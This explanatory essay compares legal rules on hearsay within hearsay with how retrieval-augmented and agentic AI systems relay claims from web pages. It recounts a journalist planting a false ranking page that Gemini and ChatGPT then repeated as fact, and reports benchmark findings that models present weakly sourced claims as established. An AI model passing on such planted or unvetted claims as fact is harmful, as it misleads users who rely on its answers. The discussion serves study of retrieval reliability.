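# Layered admissibility for retrieved content: must every document a model relays be vetted before its claims count?

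## Hearsay, retrieval and the argument for checking every layer

Hearsay is a statement made outside a legal proceeding that a party offers inside it to prove that what the statement asserts is true. Courts in the Anglo-American tradition exclude hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies. When one hearsay statement contains another, which lawyers call double hearsay, judges decide whether each is admissible on its own. AI systems that search the web before answering also relay statements about other statements. For example, a model may read a page that repeats an article, which in turn repeats what somebody told a reporter. Layered admissibility would apply the courts' standard to such systems, so that a claim from a retrieved document would count only after every link between the event and the answer had passed a check.

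### Four ways a report goes wrong

Suppose a witness testifies, "My neighbour told me the bakery was shut on Monday." If a party offers this to prove that the bakery was shut, it is hearsay, because the neighbour (the "declarant", or person who made the out-of-court statement) is not there to answer questions. If a party offers it to explain why the witness walked to a different shop, it is not hearsay, because the explanation holds even if the neighbour was wrong. The drafting committee's notes, printed with the rule in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), give a commercial example. A car maker offered customers' letters of complaint to show why it had dropped a dealer. For that purpose, it mattered only that customers had complained, not whether their complaints were fair.

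The neighbour could be wrong about the bakery in four ways. They may have looked at the wrong shop front (perception), be thinking of Sunday (memory), have a grudge against the baker (sincerity), or have said "shut" when they meant that it shut early (wording). The committee lists perception, memory and narration, and treats sincerity as an aspect of those three. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) lists lying first, and describes the wording problem as one in which the listener may misunderstand the words or take them out of context. That matters for long chains because everyone who passes on a claim was first a listener who could have misunderstood it.

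Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, sorted the same four dangers by which inference they affect. Someone who relies on a report reasons from the declarant's words to the declarant's belief, and from that belief to the event. Ambiguity and insincerity can undermine the first inference, while bad memory and faulty perception can undermine the second. So even if a listener is certain that the neighbour is honest, the neighbour may still have mistaken one shop for another.

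Courts try to expose all this by having witnesses testify under oath, in person, and subject to cross-examination. A web page comes with none of these safeguards. But the drafting committee conceded that much evidence given without them is better than much evidence given with them, and that where the alternative is no evidence at all, a blanket refusal would be "clear folly". That leaves two ways to handle a doubtful statement: keep it out altogether (exclusion), or let it in and give it less weight (weighing). The American rules start with exclusion and make exceptions.

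### From a query to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. Retrieval supplies information the model did not get before its training ended, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. Before any query arrives, the system splits its documents into passages and indexes them. When it receives a query, it may rewrite it or break it into parts. A retriever then searches the index and returns the best matches. The system adds some of these to the model's input beside the question, and the model writes an answer, often with citations.

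No step in that sequence tests whether a passage is true. AI Engineer's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a guide for developers, stresses that ranking orders passages only by how well they fit the search. It also recounts an early experiment on how much answers depend on the index. Patrick Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the term RAG in 2020, asked one model about 82 leadership positions whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. Without retraining, the model was right about 70% of the time for one date and 68% for the other when it used the matching year's index, and it did much worse with the wrong year's. An operator can therefore update a system by replacing its documents, but a false document can change the system's answers in the same way.

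A passage can also change meaning between the source and the model without anyone altering a word. In an example from the same guide, a manual reads "On paid plans, administrators may export audit logs." A careless split might cut the first three words, and the remaining text would misstate the rule even though it was copied exactly.

An agent chooses at run time whether to search, for what, and how often, whereas in a fixed pipeline the designer decides in advance when the system searches. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that alternate between a search tool and a browsing tool over many turns, and one, GPT Researcher, that gathers sources and writes reports with citations. The material reaching the final model may then include tool outputs, summaries of pages written by helper models, and notes that the system stored earlier. Raja (2026),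 in *Grading the Narrators*, considers a knowledge base that models maintain for themselves and counts at least four intermediaries between a fact and a reader: the original source, the program that extracts its text, the model that compiles the text into an article, and the model that answers from the article. Any of them can omit, distort or invent something.

In an invented example, a spokesperson tells a reporter that a factory fire injured 12 people, and the reporter publishes an article. A second site rewrites the article without calling anyone. A helper model summarises the second site's page, and the main model, which has seen only the summary, answers a user's question with "12 were injured".

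Each point where someone or something restates the claim, and could get it wrong, is a layer. The spokesperson may have reasons to want a low number, or may have counted only employees. The reporter may have misheard. The second site may have turned "a spokesperson said 12" into plain "12", and the helper model may have dropped the words "so far". The user sees an unqualified statement and can't tell which of these things happened, if any did.

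### The argument

The case for carrying the courts' rule over to such systems runs as follows.

1. A claim that a model relays from a page has the structure of a statement inside a statement.
2. Such a claim is only as good as its layers allow. Agreement among pages does not cure a weak layer unless the pages are independent, meaning that they did not get the claim from one another or from a common origin.
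3. Designers cannot rely on models to discount material that nobody has vetted, so a system must exclude that material and not merely weigh it.
4. A system can check each layer at a bearable cost.

Therefore a system must vet every document before the document's claims count.

Raja comes close to this argument, describing the double-hearsay rule as "a legal weakest-link principle" and proposing that no chain should earn more trust than its least reliable step, unless independent chains support the same claim. Independence matters because five more sites copying the second site's story about the fire would give no more reason to believe the number 12. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models mistake many echoes of one weak origin for corroboration.

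The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Someone could accept that relayed claims are nested and that weak layers weaken them, and conclude only that a model should give them less weight. Exclusion follows only if models weigh claims badly, which depends on the model. The early evidence is split. Seven of the twelve models that Jiao and colleagues tested presented weakly sourced claims as established in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five did so in 5% or fewer.

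If a model cannot be trusted to discount a poor source, it is also not obvious why a model should be trusted to vet one, and at the scale of the web models will do most of the vetting. The argument for checking every layer still holds if judging a source and writing an answer are separable tasks, because a system could then judge sources well in one step and apply the result in another. The tasks may be separable, since Jiao and colleagues found that models identify weak sources considerably better than they use that knowledge when answering.

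Strict layered checking takes computing time and also withholds good answers. Raja tried the weakest-link scheme on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. It quarantined every claim whose chain contained a rejected source, as intended. But with the content check Raja used, the scheme could not raise coverage, the share of claims a system serves, above 4.8%. One prototype doesn't settle whether layered checking is practical, but it suggests that a filter can look excellent when judged by what it stops and still let very little through.

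The argument also moves from premises about claims to a conclusion about documents. In *Williamson* the U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar choice between judging a confession as a whole and judging each remark in it. Police had caught Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine, and he confessed and named Williamson as the owner. The hearsay rule has an exception for statements that damage the speaker, on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they believe them. The Court held that the exception covered only the individual remarks that damaged Harris, not the rest of his narrative, since a good way to lie is to mix in some truth. An article about the factory fire could likewise have the right address and the wrong number of injured, so passing it as a whole would be a coarser test than the one the Court applied.

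### What "count" and "vetted" can mean

Two words in the conclusion are ambiguous, and what it requires depends on how they are read. A claim can "count" when the system *shows* it to the user, such as by listing the second site's page among the results. It can count when the model *asserts* it, stating in its own voice that 12 people were injured. Or it can count when the system *acts* on it, such as by entering 12 casualties in an insurer's database before anyone has read the entry.

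These call for different amounts of care, and the courts' choice between admitting and excluding fits them poorly. Jiao and colleagues instead use a graded policy. Direct or verified evidence permits assertion, a first-hand report permits only attribution to its source, and a relayed or unverified report permits only a hedged statement. They reserve "hearsay" for reports that have passed through an intermediary, whereas in court a first-hand report made outside the proceeding is already hearsay. Where a system acts, a caveat in the text may have no effect. For example, a warning that the casualty figure is unconfirmed is useless if the software that writes to the database reads only the number. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that the result of a check needs a dependable route to the action it is supposed to govern.

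"Vetted" is just as ambiguous. Vetting a claim can mean confirming that it *faithfully copies* what the source stated, that the source is *reliable*, or that the claim is *true*. AI Engineer separates support from truth, noting that an answer can perfectly match a mistaken source and that a correct answer can lack any support in the passages supplied.

Some combinations are far more plausible than others. Requiring proof that a page is true before a system may even show it would be absurd, because people often need to see a doubtful page in order to question it, and a system that could already establish the truth would have little use for the page. Requiring a faithful copy before the model asserts anything is modest and probably takes little effort. The danger is that the argument will switch between these two requirements. Premise 4 is easiest to believe when vetting means comparing the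 answer with the page, but premise 3 is based on a worry about bad sources, which that comparison can't detect.

### The hot-dog champion

An incident from early 2026 shows the difference. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* recounts that he put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that within 24 hours both Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact. Google's Gemini reproduced his text almost word for word, both in its app and in the AI Overviews above search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, although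 Gizmodo leaves open whether it was more discerning or just slower.

A check for faithful copying would easily have passed Gemini's answer. A check on the source might have passed or failed it, because the page was on a personal site with little traffic, but its author was a real BBC technology journalist writing about technology journalists. Only a check on the claim itself, such as a search for any other trace of the contest, would clearly have caught the error. The chain had just one author, one page and one model, so the episode is good evidence that origins matter, but we can't infer much from it about what happens over many layers.

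Germain's test is easier to dismiss as a stunt because no other page competed with his on the subject he picked, but plenty of serious questions also have thin coverage. He found AI answers repeating a cannabis brand's false statement that its gummies had no side effects. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a ProPublica journalist's brief panic over a company website that advertised more than 850 employees and six global oil hubs. The company was legally real, but the website was fiction. Germain also pointed out that people seldom click the links under an AI answer. For those readers, a citation does little to distinguish what the system shows from what it asserts.

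Google has since stated that its spam policies cover AI responses, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported in May. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the new wording to the BBC test, but notes Google's position that the wording only clarifies existing rules.

The answers had changed before that, in different ways. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. Pressed further, it mentioned a misinformation case but would not name Germain, and it linked to neither his page nor his BBC report. ChatGPT, also after some pressing, used the page that Google had excluded. It named Germain, linked to the page, and explained that the story came mainly from a single misleading or humorous source.

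## How courts treat a statement inside a statement

Google's overview excluded the hot-dog page, whereas ChatGPT cited it with a warning. Legal systems have faced the same choice for much longer, and they disagree about how to handle a chain of statements. American federal courts require every hearsay layer to qualify for admission on its own. English criminal courts apply an additional test to chains, while English civil courts admit chains of any length and then decide how much weight to give them.

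### Rule 805 and the hospital record

Under Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the hearsay rule does not exclude a hearsay statement that contains another if "each part of the combined statements conforms with an exception to the rule". The drafting committee's notes, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints under the text, give the example of a hospital record in which an employee wrote down a patient's age as stated by the patient's wife. Suppose a party later offers the record to prove the patient's age.

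The outer layer, the employee's entry, comes under the exception for records of a regularly conducted activity, usually called business records. Someone must have made the record at or near the time, from information supplied by a person with knowledge, and the organisation must make and keep such records as a regular practice. A custodian has to show all this, in person or by certificate, and the judge can still refuse a record whose source or method of preparation looks untrustworthy. The committee listed the usual reasons for trusting such records, among them systematic checking, habits of precision and the employee's duty to be accurate. Those reasons apply to the employee but not to the wife, who does not work there.

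Her statement, the inner layer, needs its own exception, and the committee suggested two. People who seek medical care have a strong motive to be truthful, so courts admit statements made for diagnosis or treatment, even when the listener is an ambulance driver or a relative. Courts also admit statements about family history, or "pedigree", if the speaker is unavailable to testify. The committee concluded that with either exception, "each link in the chain falls under sufficient assurances".

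Courts apply the medical exception sentence by sentence. A patient's remark that a car hit him would qualify because it bears on treatment, but his remark that the car had run a red light would not. One hospital record can therefore contain both admissible and inadmissible claims from the same speaker, much like the confession in *Williamson*.

The wife in the example was presumably not at her husband's birth, so he or his family must have told her his age. The committee insisted that declarants in general need firsthand knowledge, but a Senate committee reviewing the rules conceded that pedigree statements are "admittedly and necessarily based largely on word of mouth". The drafters' example of a two-layer chain therefore has at least three layers, and the family-history exception lets the statement in without anyone examining the extra one. American courts trace a claim to a kind of speaker,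 in a kind of situation, that they are willing to trust, rather than always to the event itself. A system that vetted every layer would be stricter than the rule that inspired it.

Under Rule 805, the judge decides whether each statement belongs to an accepted category, not whether the wife had the age right. The committee quoted one scholar's view that for a judge to exclude evidence out of disbelief would be "altogether atypical, extraordinary". Once the record is admitted, the opponent may attack the wife's credibility as though she had testified, and the jury may disbelieve her. Even if the record passes Rule 805, the judge could exclude it on other grounds, such as irrelevance, because the committee deliberately worded the exceptions to lift only the hearsay bar.

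In American courts, a judge may consider hearsay when deciding whether to admit a hearsay statement, because the hearsay rule does not bind judges on preliminary questions of fact. A retrieval system built on this model could use unvetted pages as evidence about whether to trust another page.

Hawaii adopted an identical rule. Its official commentary, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 805 Hearsay within hearsay* (1980), goes further and claims that if every level qualifies, the guarantee of trustworthiness is "as great as for single-level hearsay". This is hard to believe, because even if the wife and the employee are both very reliable, the record will be wrong if either makes a mistake. Rule 805 has no way to add up these small risks, so a chain of ten statements with ten exceptions would pass as easily as a chain of two.

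### The policeman's report

The leading American case on an informant whose statement fits no hearsay exception is *Johnson v. Lutz*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1930. A motorcyclist died in a collision with a truck, and his estate sued the truck's owners. Witnesses disagreed sharply about how the collision happened. The defendants offered as evidence a report that a policeman had filed at the station house. The trial judge excluded it, and the defendants appealed on that ground alone.

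A 1928 New York statute seemed to support their position. It made any record admissible if someone made it in the regular course of business, and "business" included every profession and occupation. Under the statute, the record-maker's lack of personal knowledge could affect the record's weight but not its admissibility. Policemen routinely file accident reports, and on the statute's plain wording it hardly mattered that this policeman had not seen the accident.

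The court looked at why the legislature had passed the statute. Since an 1815 decision, New York shopkeepers had been able to prove a debt from their account books only after showing, among other things, that the books were honest and that they kept no clerk. This rule suited small shops but had become unworkable for large firms. In 1927 a research committee proposed a reform to bring the courts into line with commercial practice, and the legislature enacted its text word for word. Firms trust their own books because the people who supply the entries do so as part of their jobs. Under the new law, a shop no longer had to call as a witness every clerk who had sold something on the account. In the court's view, the law did not extend to information volunteered by outsiders.

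The policeman arrived after the collision and took statements from bystanders, who had no duty to tell him anything. Nobody knew whether they had seen the accident or had, in the court's words, "stated what some other persons had told them". His report might therefore have had two layers or three, and it did not show which. The court held that the trial judge was right to exclude it.

The federal drafters followed this decision when they wrote their own business-records exception. They wrote that if the person supplying the information is not acting in the regular course of the business, "an essential link is broken", and it is "of no avail" that someone recorded the information scrupulously. Accurate recording does not make an unreliable informant reliable. Gemini's nearly word-for-word copy of the hot-dog ranking had the same defect as the policeman's report, since both accurately repeated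 what an unreliable informant had said.

Courts have generally admitted the parts of police reports that record what the officer saw, so if the policeman had measured skid marks, those measurements could have been admitted. Under Rule 805, the bystanders' remarks might have qualified separately. A remark about the crash by someone still shaken by it, for example, could fall under the exception for excited utterances. But the committee noted that courts hesitate to admit such a remark when the bystander is unidentified and only the remark itself suggests that he or she saw anything.

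A duty to report is an imperfect test of reliability, as the drafters knew. John Henry Wigmore, author of the standard American treatise on evidence, disagreed with the approach in *Johnson v. Lutz*. People with a duty to report can also have a motive to lie. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a case about a collision at a crossing, a railroad wanted to use an accident report by its own engineer, who had since died. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the report's exclusion because the railroad's business was running trains and the report was for use in litigation. The court below had called the engineer's statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". One judge on that court objected that hardly any grocer's account book could be admitted under such a test.

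Conversely, people with no duty can be good sources. An Illinois court once accepted a church record as proof that a child had been baptized, and so had been born by that date, but not as proof of the child's age. The federal drafters dropped the duty requirement for religious records, reasoning that families are unlikely to give false information on such occasions. A disinterested bystander may be a better source than an employee whose job is at stake. Courts want care and honesty, and they use duty as a proxy because a judge can verify it easily.

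### England's additional test for chains

In English criminal trials hearsay is inadmissible unless a statute or an old common-law rule lets it in, the parties agree to it, or the court finds that the interests of justice call for it. Section 121 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, headed *Additional requirement for admissibility of multiple hearsay*, applies when someone offers one hearsay statement to prove that an earlier one was made. The later statement must then satisfy one of three further conditions:

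- either statement is admissible as a business document, as a witness's inconsistent statement, or as another kind of previous statement by a witness;
- all parties agree;
- the court is satisfied that the evidence is so valuable, given how reliable the statements appear, that the interests of justice require its admission.

The official explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* (2003) reserve the last of these for exceptional circumstances. The first differs from Rule 805 because of the word "either". An American judge needs an exception for every layer, whereas section 121 is satisfied if either statement is on a short list of favoured types.

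The High Court of Justice's *Maher v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2006) shows how the section applies to a chain much like the one in *Johnson v. Lutz*. Susan Dennis and her husband saw a driver reverse a Mini into a parked car outside a supermarket, look at the damage and leave. Mrs Dennis left a note of the Mini's registration number under the damaged car's wiper. The owner's girlfriend, Nichola McDonough, found the note and read the number to the police by telephone, and a clerk typed it into the incident log. The note had disappeared by the trial. The magistrates admitted the log as a business document and convicted the driver of careless driving and of failing to stop and report the accident.

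The High Court held that they had used the wrong route. The business-document route requires the original supplier of the information to have personal knowledge, which Mrs Dennis had. It also requires everyone who passes the information along to have received it in the course of a trade, profession or other occupation, and McDonough received it while out shopping. Counsel pointed out that the result would have been different if Mrs Dennis had given the number to the car-park attendant, though there is little reason to think an attendant would have read it out more accurately.

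In *Johnson v. Lutz*, the New York court required whoever supplied the information to have a duty to do so. The English statute lets a passer-by supply it if she has personal knowledge of the matter, but requires everyone who passes it on to be acting in the course of their work.

The judges still upheld the conviction because the log met the exceptional-value test. The driver had admitted being in that car park in that car, and reversing out of a space. If someone had garbled the number before it reached the log, it would have been extraordinary for the result to match a car that was there at the time and fitted the description. This reasoning makes a copying error very unlikely, but it does less to rule out a mistake by Mrs Dennis, who could have noted the wrong car in the same car park. The court observed that the defence could have cross-examined her about that. Mr Justice Leveson added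 that courts should work through any multiple hearsay in stages, "so that each link in the multiple chain can be tested".

Not every statement from an unidentified person is admissible by this route. CrimeLine's *Nico Brown [2019] EWCA Crim 1143* describes an earlier appeal, *R v Ford* (2010), in which an unknown woman had handed a police officer a note with a registration number, saying that she did not want to get involved. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution could not use it. If the prosecution wants to keep a witness anonymous, the evidence has to satisfy separate legislation on anonymous witnesses.

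### Weight only

Under the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* (vLex, 1995), English civil courts can no longer exclude evidence for being hearsay. The Act's definition includes "hearsay of whatever degree", so a fifth-hand statement is as admissible as a second-hand one.

The Act replaces a general bar on hearsay with safeguards. A party who plans to use hearsay should give the opponent notice and, on request, details. Evidence is still admissible if the party fails to do this, but the court may give it less weight. The opponent may ask the court's permission to call the original speaker for cross-examination, and may attack an absent speaker's credibility. The Act still excludes statements by people who would not have been competent as witnesses when they made them.

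Section 4, headed *Considerations relevant to weighing of hearsay evidence*, tells judges to have regard to anything that bears on reliability when they decide what weight, "if any", to give the evidence. It lists six considerations in particular:

- whether the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker as a witness;
- whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events;
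- whether the evidence involves multiple hearsay;
- whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent;
- whether the original statement was an edited account, or one made in collaboration with someone else or for a particular purpose;
- whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper evaluation.

Multiple hearsay is one item in a list here, whereas criminal law has a separate section on it. The Act does not rank the items or assign them numbers.

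A 2023 case had nearly the same kind of evidence as *Ford* but the opposite result. A black Mercedes cut in front of a family's car on the A10 and drove off, and the family's car crashed, badly injuring a nine-year-old boy. An anonymous caller told the police that he had followed the Mercedes, and gave its registration number. The car belonged to a Mr Sestras, who denied any involvement. According to Crown Office Chambers' *Brown v Sestras* (2023), the passengers' descriptions fitted Mr Sestras, his wife and his car. A number-plate camera had also recorded the car on the A10 at about the right time, and his own evidence was inconsistent. The judge found that he was the driver. 39 Essex Chambers' *Successful claimant* (2023), an account from the winning side's barristers' chambers, acknowledges that only the anonymous call supplied the registration number. But the judge could check the call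 against several pieces of evidence that did not come from the caller.

*Welsh v Stokes*, a 2007 Court of Appeal decision, had no such support. Aimee Welsh, aged 17, was injured while riding and could not remember how it happened. According to Horse & Hound, nobody ever traced the only eyewitness, and the trial judge relied on a passing motorist who had spoken to that person to conclude that the horse had reared because it was unwilling to go forward. According to the summary in *Welsh v Stokes and Another*, the appeal failed because the judge had properly considered each factor in section 4.

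Lord Justice Dyson accepted that it can be unfair to hold someone liable on evidence they cannot challenge. But giving the evidence no weight would also have been unfair, because the claim would then inevitably have failed. In the passage 39 Essex Chambers quote, he wrote that courts should be particularly careful when a case depends entirely on hearsay, but that no rule of law forbids them to rely on it merely because it is uncorroborated.

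These two civil cases show that a judge may accept a claim whose originator is unknown, as is the case for much of what a model retrieves. Neither case involved a long chain, so they don't show how well judges discount a claim after its fourth retelling.

### Why the American drafters kept categories

The federal drafters could have chosen a system like the one England later adopted for civil cases. They considered admitting all hearsay, letting the judge decide case by case, or revising the traditional categories. The published note is brief, but an earlier draft, the Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, argues the choice at length.

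The main argument for admitting everything is simplicity, since it would end two centuries of hairsplitting. According to the draft, it would also change little when the original speaker is available, because either side could still call that person, and the main question would be which side has to. But when the speaker has died or disappeared, free admission would treat a casual letter like sworn testimony from an earlier trial and require nothing to make up for the lost cross-examination. The committee would not accept that. In criminal cases, the Constitution also gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. A model reading web pages can't question the author, so it is nearly always in the position of a court whose witness has disappeared, and the option of calling the speaker rarely helps.

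Jack Weinstein, then a law professor, was the leading advocate of case-by-case decisions. He proposed that judges weigh a statement's value as evidence against the risk of prejudice, the time it would take, and the availability of better evidence. Parties would give notice of hearsay, judges could comment on it to the jury, and courts would have more power over verdicts that rested on it. The traditional exceptions would remain as guides to reliability. The draft mentions as an encouraging precedent that courts had once barred parties to a case, spouses and felons from testifying at all, but later let them testify and left jurors to take their interests or records into account.

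The committee called this argument impressive in the draft but rejected it because rulings would vary with the judge, and lawyers could not prepare a case without knowing whether their main evidence would be admissible. Judges would also have to rule on credibility, which is traditionally the jury's job. The committee objected that notice would not fix the weaknesses of hearsay, because surprise was never the main problem with it. Some of these objections apply only to trials, since a model that answers questions has no jury. Predictability matters more generally, because developers who want to test a filter before deploying it need to know what it will do.

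The remaining option was to use categories, which had many critics. One model code listed 31 exceptions, and Wigmore took more than a thousand pages to cover the subject. The draft replies that only ten or a dozen are likely to come up in ordinary cases. It gives more weight to the complaint that categories fail to separate good hearsay from bad. Under the traditional rules, for example, courts admitted a dying person's statement about the killer in a homicide trial but not in other cases. The draft agrees that this is illogical, and says it could mean either that lawyers had drawn the categories badly or that no set of categories would work.

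The drafters relied on better categories of admissible statements, but they also included a provision for statements that fit no category and had comparable guarantees of trustworthiness. The House of Representatives struck out one such provision because it would make the law too uncertain, and Congress eventually restored a narrower version that required advance notice to the other side. So even the American system, the strictest of the three about admitting statements, gives judges some discretion to assess them individually.

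### The factory fire under the three designs

Suppose a party wants to prove that the factory fire injured 12 people but has only the second site's page, a rewrite of an article that quoted a spokesperson. The models come later in the chain and have no obvious counterpart in these cases, so we leave them out for now.

| Design | What the court tests | Likely result for the page |
| --- | --- | --- |
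| A gate at each layer (US federal courts) | Whether every hearsay statement fits an exception | Excluded, because the rewrite has no convincing exception |
| An extra gate for chains (English criminal courts) | Ordinary admissibility, then the conditions in section 121 | Possibly admitted as a business document, unless the court doubts its reliability |
| Weight only (English civil courts) | How much the evidence is worth | Admitted, probably with little weight |

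In the American court, the spokesperson's statement may be the easiest layer to admit. If an injured worker sues the factory's owner, and the spokesperson is the owner's employee speaking about a matter within the job, the rules do not treat the statement as hearsay. If the owner offers the same statement to show that only 12 people were hurt, it needs a hearsay exception. The article needs one too. The second site's rewrite is the hardest layer to admit because its writer called nobody. Even if the site publishes such pages routinely, the judge could exclude this one because of how the writer prepared it. The party would then need to find the article or, better still, the reporter, so requiring each layer to qualify gives people a reason to use sources closer to the original statement.

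The English criminal court might be more generous if the spokesperson, or whoever counted the injured, had personal knowledge. The reporter and the second site's writer both received the number in the course of their occupations, so they satisfy the requirement that McDonough failed, even though she probably took more care over her telephone call than the writer took over the page. The court can exclude a business document when the way someone supplied or received the information makes it doubtful, and it would have reason to do so here. If it did, the party could still try to show exceptional value, perhaps by producing a hospital's list of 12 admissions that night, but that list would be better evidence than the page.

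An English civil court would admit the page, but nearly every consideration in section 4 counts against giving it weight. The party could have looked for the spokesperson, who may have wanted a low number. The page is an edited account of an article that was itself second-hand, and a count made while the building was still burning may have been out of date within hours. A judge who noticed all this could give the page no weight, which would have the same effect as excluding it. The American rule would exclude the page even if the person deciding the case would have believed it, while the English civil rule depends on that person noticing the problems.

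## What counts as a layer when a model relays a page

Courts count layers by counting the people who made statements. The factory-fire chain starts with people and ends with software, and the cases on hearsay within hearsay deal only with the people. Under Premise 1, a claim a model relays from a page has the structure of a statement inside a statement. Whether that is right depends on which software restates the claim and which only transmits it.

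### Copies and restatements

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, distinguish generative from non-generative steps to find where unsupported content first appears in a pipeline. A non-generative step outputs only unmodified stretches of its input, while a generative step may alter the text or add to it. By this definition, ordinary RAG has one generative step, the final model's answer. Steps that use a language model are normally generative, though a designer can build exceptions by restricting what the model can output.

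The word "may" matters. Gemini's hot-dog answer repeated the page almost word for word, but the step that produced it could have changed anything, and a reader had to compare the answer with the page to find out that it hadn't. A program that can only paste in a quotation is a different kind of link because it can't change the wording.

Here is the factory-fire chain under that definition.

| Link | Kind | What can go wrong |
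| --- | --- | --- |
| The spokesperson tells the reporter "12" | A person asserting something | All four hearsay dangers, including a motive to keep the number low |
| The reporter writes the article | A person asserting something | All four again, starting with a misheard number |
| The second site rewrites the article | A person asserting something, or a generated restatement | "A spokesperson said 12" becomes "12" |
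| Software stores, splits and ranks the page | A mechanical copy | Lost context, or an old version |
| The helper model summarises the page | A generated restatement | "So far" disappears |
| The main model answers the user | A generated restatement | Invention, or details from some other page |

That makes five layers and one mechanical link. Five is a minimum, since the spokesperson may have got the figure from a shift manager. The third row is also uncertain, because pages seldom indicate whether a person or a program wrote them.

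Courts treat a photocopied letter as one statement, not two, and ask separately whether the copy is genuine. Storage and search should likewise add no layer, though the copy still needs checking. Three of the four dangers, insincerity, faulty memory and mistaken perception, don't apply to an index. The fourth, misleading wording, still does, as with the manual that lost "On paid plans". A copy can also go stale. If the newspaper raised its figure to 15 at midnight, a page stored at ten o'clock would still have 12. A simple program can catch both faults by comparing the copy with the current original.

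The four dangers apply less neatly to generated restatements. Neither model saw the fire, so the danger in perception is that a model misreads a page, much as the reporter could mishear the spokesperson. Memory is still a danger because a model can draw on its training as well as the text in its input. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a fact can vanish from the intermediate summaries and reappear in the final output because the model learned it in training. This does no harm if the fact is famous and true, but the model could supply a casualty figure from an earlier fire at the same factory in the same way, and it would look no different in the answer. Insincerity is the hardest danger to apply because a model has no job at the factory to protect, although the company that operates the model may have its own interests in what users hear.

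People also invent things and drop qualifiers, but their errors are easier to anticipate. A person who embellishes usually has a motive that a cross-examiner can look for, whereas a model can drop a qualifier like "so far" just because it is shortening a page.

Merging sources causes more trouble for premise 1. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a system concludes that John worked at Company A before Company B. One input contains only the fact that John worked at Company A, and another only that Company B was his last job. Neither supports the conclusion alone, but together they do. Merging can also produce a false claim. Suppose one page reports that 12 people were hurt in the fire, another reports that 12 people were on the night shift, and the model concludes that the fire injured the whole night shift, which nobody said. Everyone behind both pages could be honest, careful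 and right, and the conclusion would still be false if some of the injured were firefighters. A judge applying Rule 805 tests each part of a combined statement, but here the parts are fine and the mistake is in how the model joined them.

Metropolitansky and Larson's framework has the opposite limitation from hearsay law. It covers the half of the chain that hearsay law neglects, but it leaves out errors that start in the source documents because it treats those documents as the truth. This makes sense for book summaries, one of the two kinds of output they tested, since a novel's text determines its plot. The framework wouldn't help with the hot-dog page.

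So premise 1 holds for restatements, whether by a person or a model, but not for copies. A claim that a model assembles from several pages resembles an opinion more than hearsay, and courts apply different rules to opinions.

### The model as a declarant

If a generated restatement is a layer, how would the law classify the model that generates it? Lawyers have proposed three answers, which lead to different layer counts for the same chain.

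One answer is that the model is a declarant, like the neighbour who talked about the bakery. The federal rules don't currently allow this, because they define a statement as something a *person* asserts. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the hearsay definition to statements by AI and use the existing framework to decide which ones courts should admit. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If a colleague had reached that conclusion, the officer generally could not repeat it in court.

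Premise 1 is strongest on this view. The helper model's summary and the main model's answer would each need an exception, in addition to any needed for the spokesperson, the reporter and the second site. It is less clear which exceptions they could satisfy. Several traditional exceptions depend on human motives, such as a patient's wish for the right treatment, and no comparable motive lies behind a summary. The business-records exception is more promising because it depends on routine and checking, but under *Johnson v. Lutz* it would not cover information from outsiders. The remaining option is the general provision for trustworthy statements that fit no category. A judge who used it would have to ask how reliable the system is, which is much the same inquiry as under the rules on experts.

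The committee that maintains the federal evidence rules is doubtful for another reason. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), its chair, considers the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, because the solution to hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This reason is puzzling, since the hearsay rule applies to statements by people who have died, and nobody can cross-examine them either. But a party who loses a hearsay argument can often find the speaker, and that remedy is missing when the statement comes from a model.

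### The model as an instrument

The second answer is that a model is a measuring device. The Haub Advocacy Blog lists breathalyzer readings, GPS tracks and security-system logs as uncontroversial examples of evidence that is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. It treats chatbots and voice assistants as disputed, since their output is meant to sound human. *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a lawyer who formerly chaired the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, argues that AI output is machine-generated information, not testimony or human opinion.

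A federal court in Tennessee took the instrument view in *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, decided in July 2025. A policyholder sued its insurer for wrongly denying coverage. The insurer asked for judgment without a trial and offered a "wind verification report" as evidence. According to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the system that produced the report combined storm models with artificial intelligence, radar data and "real-world observations" to analyse what had happened. The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay.

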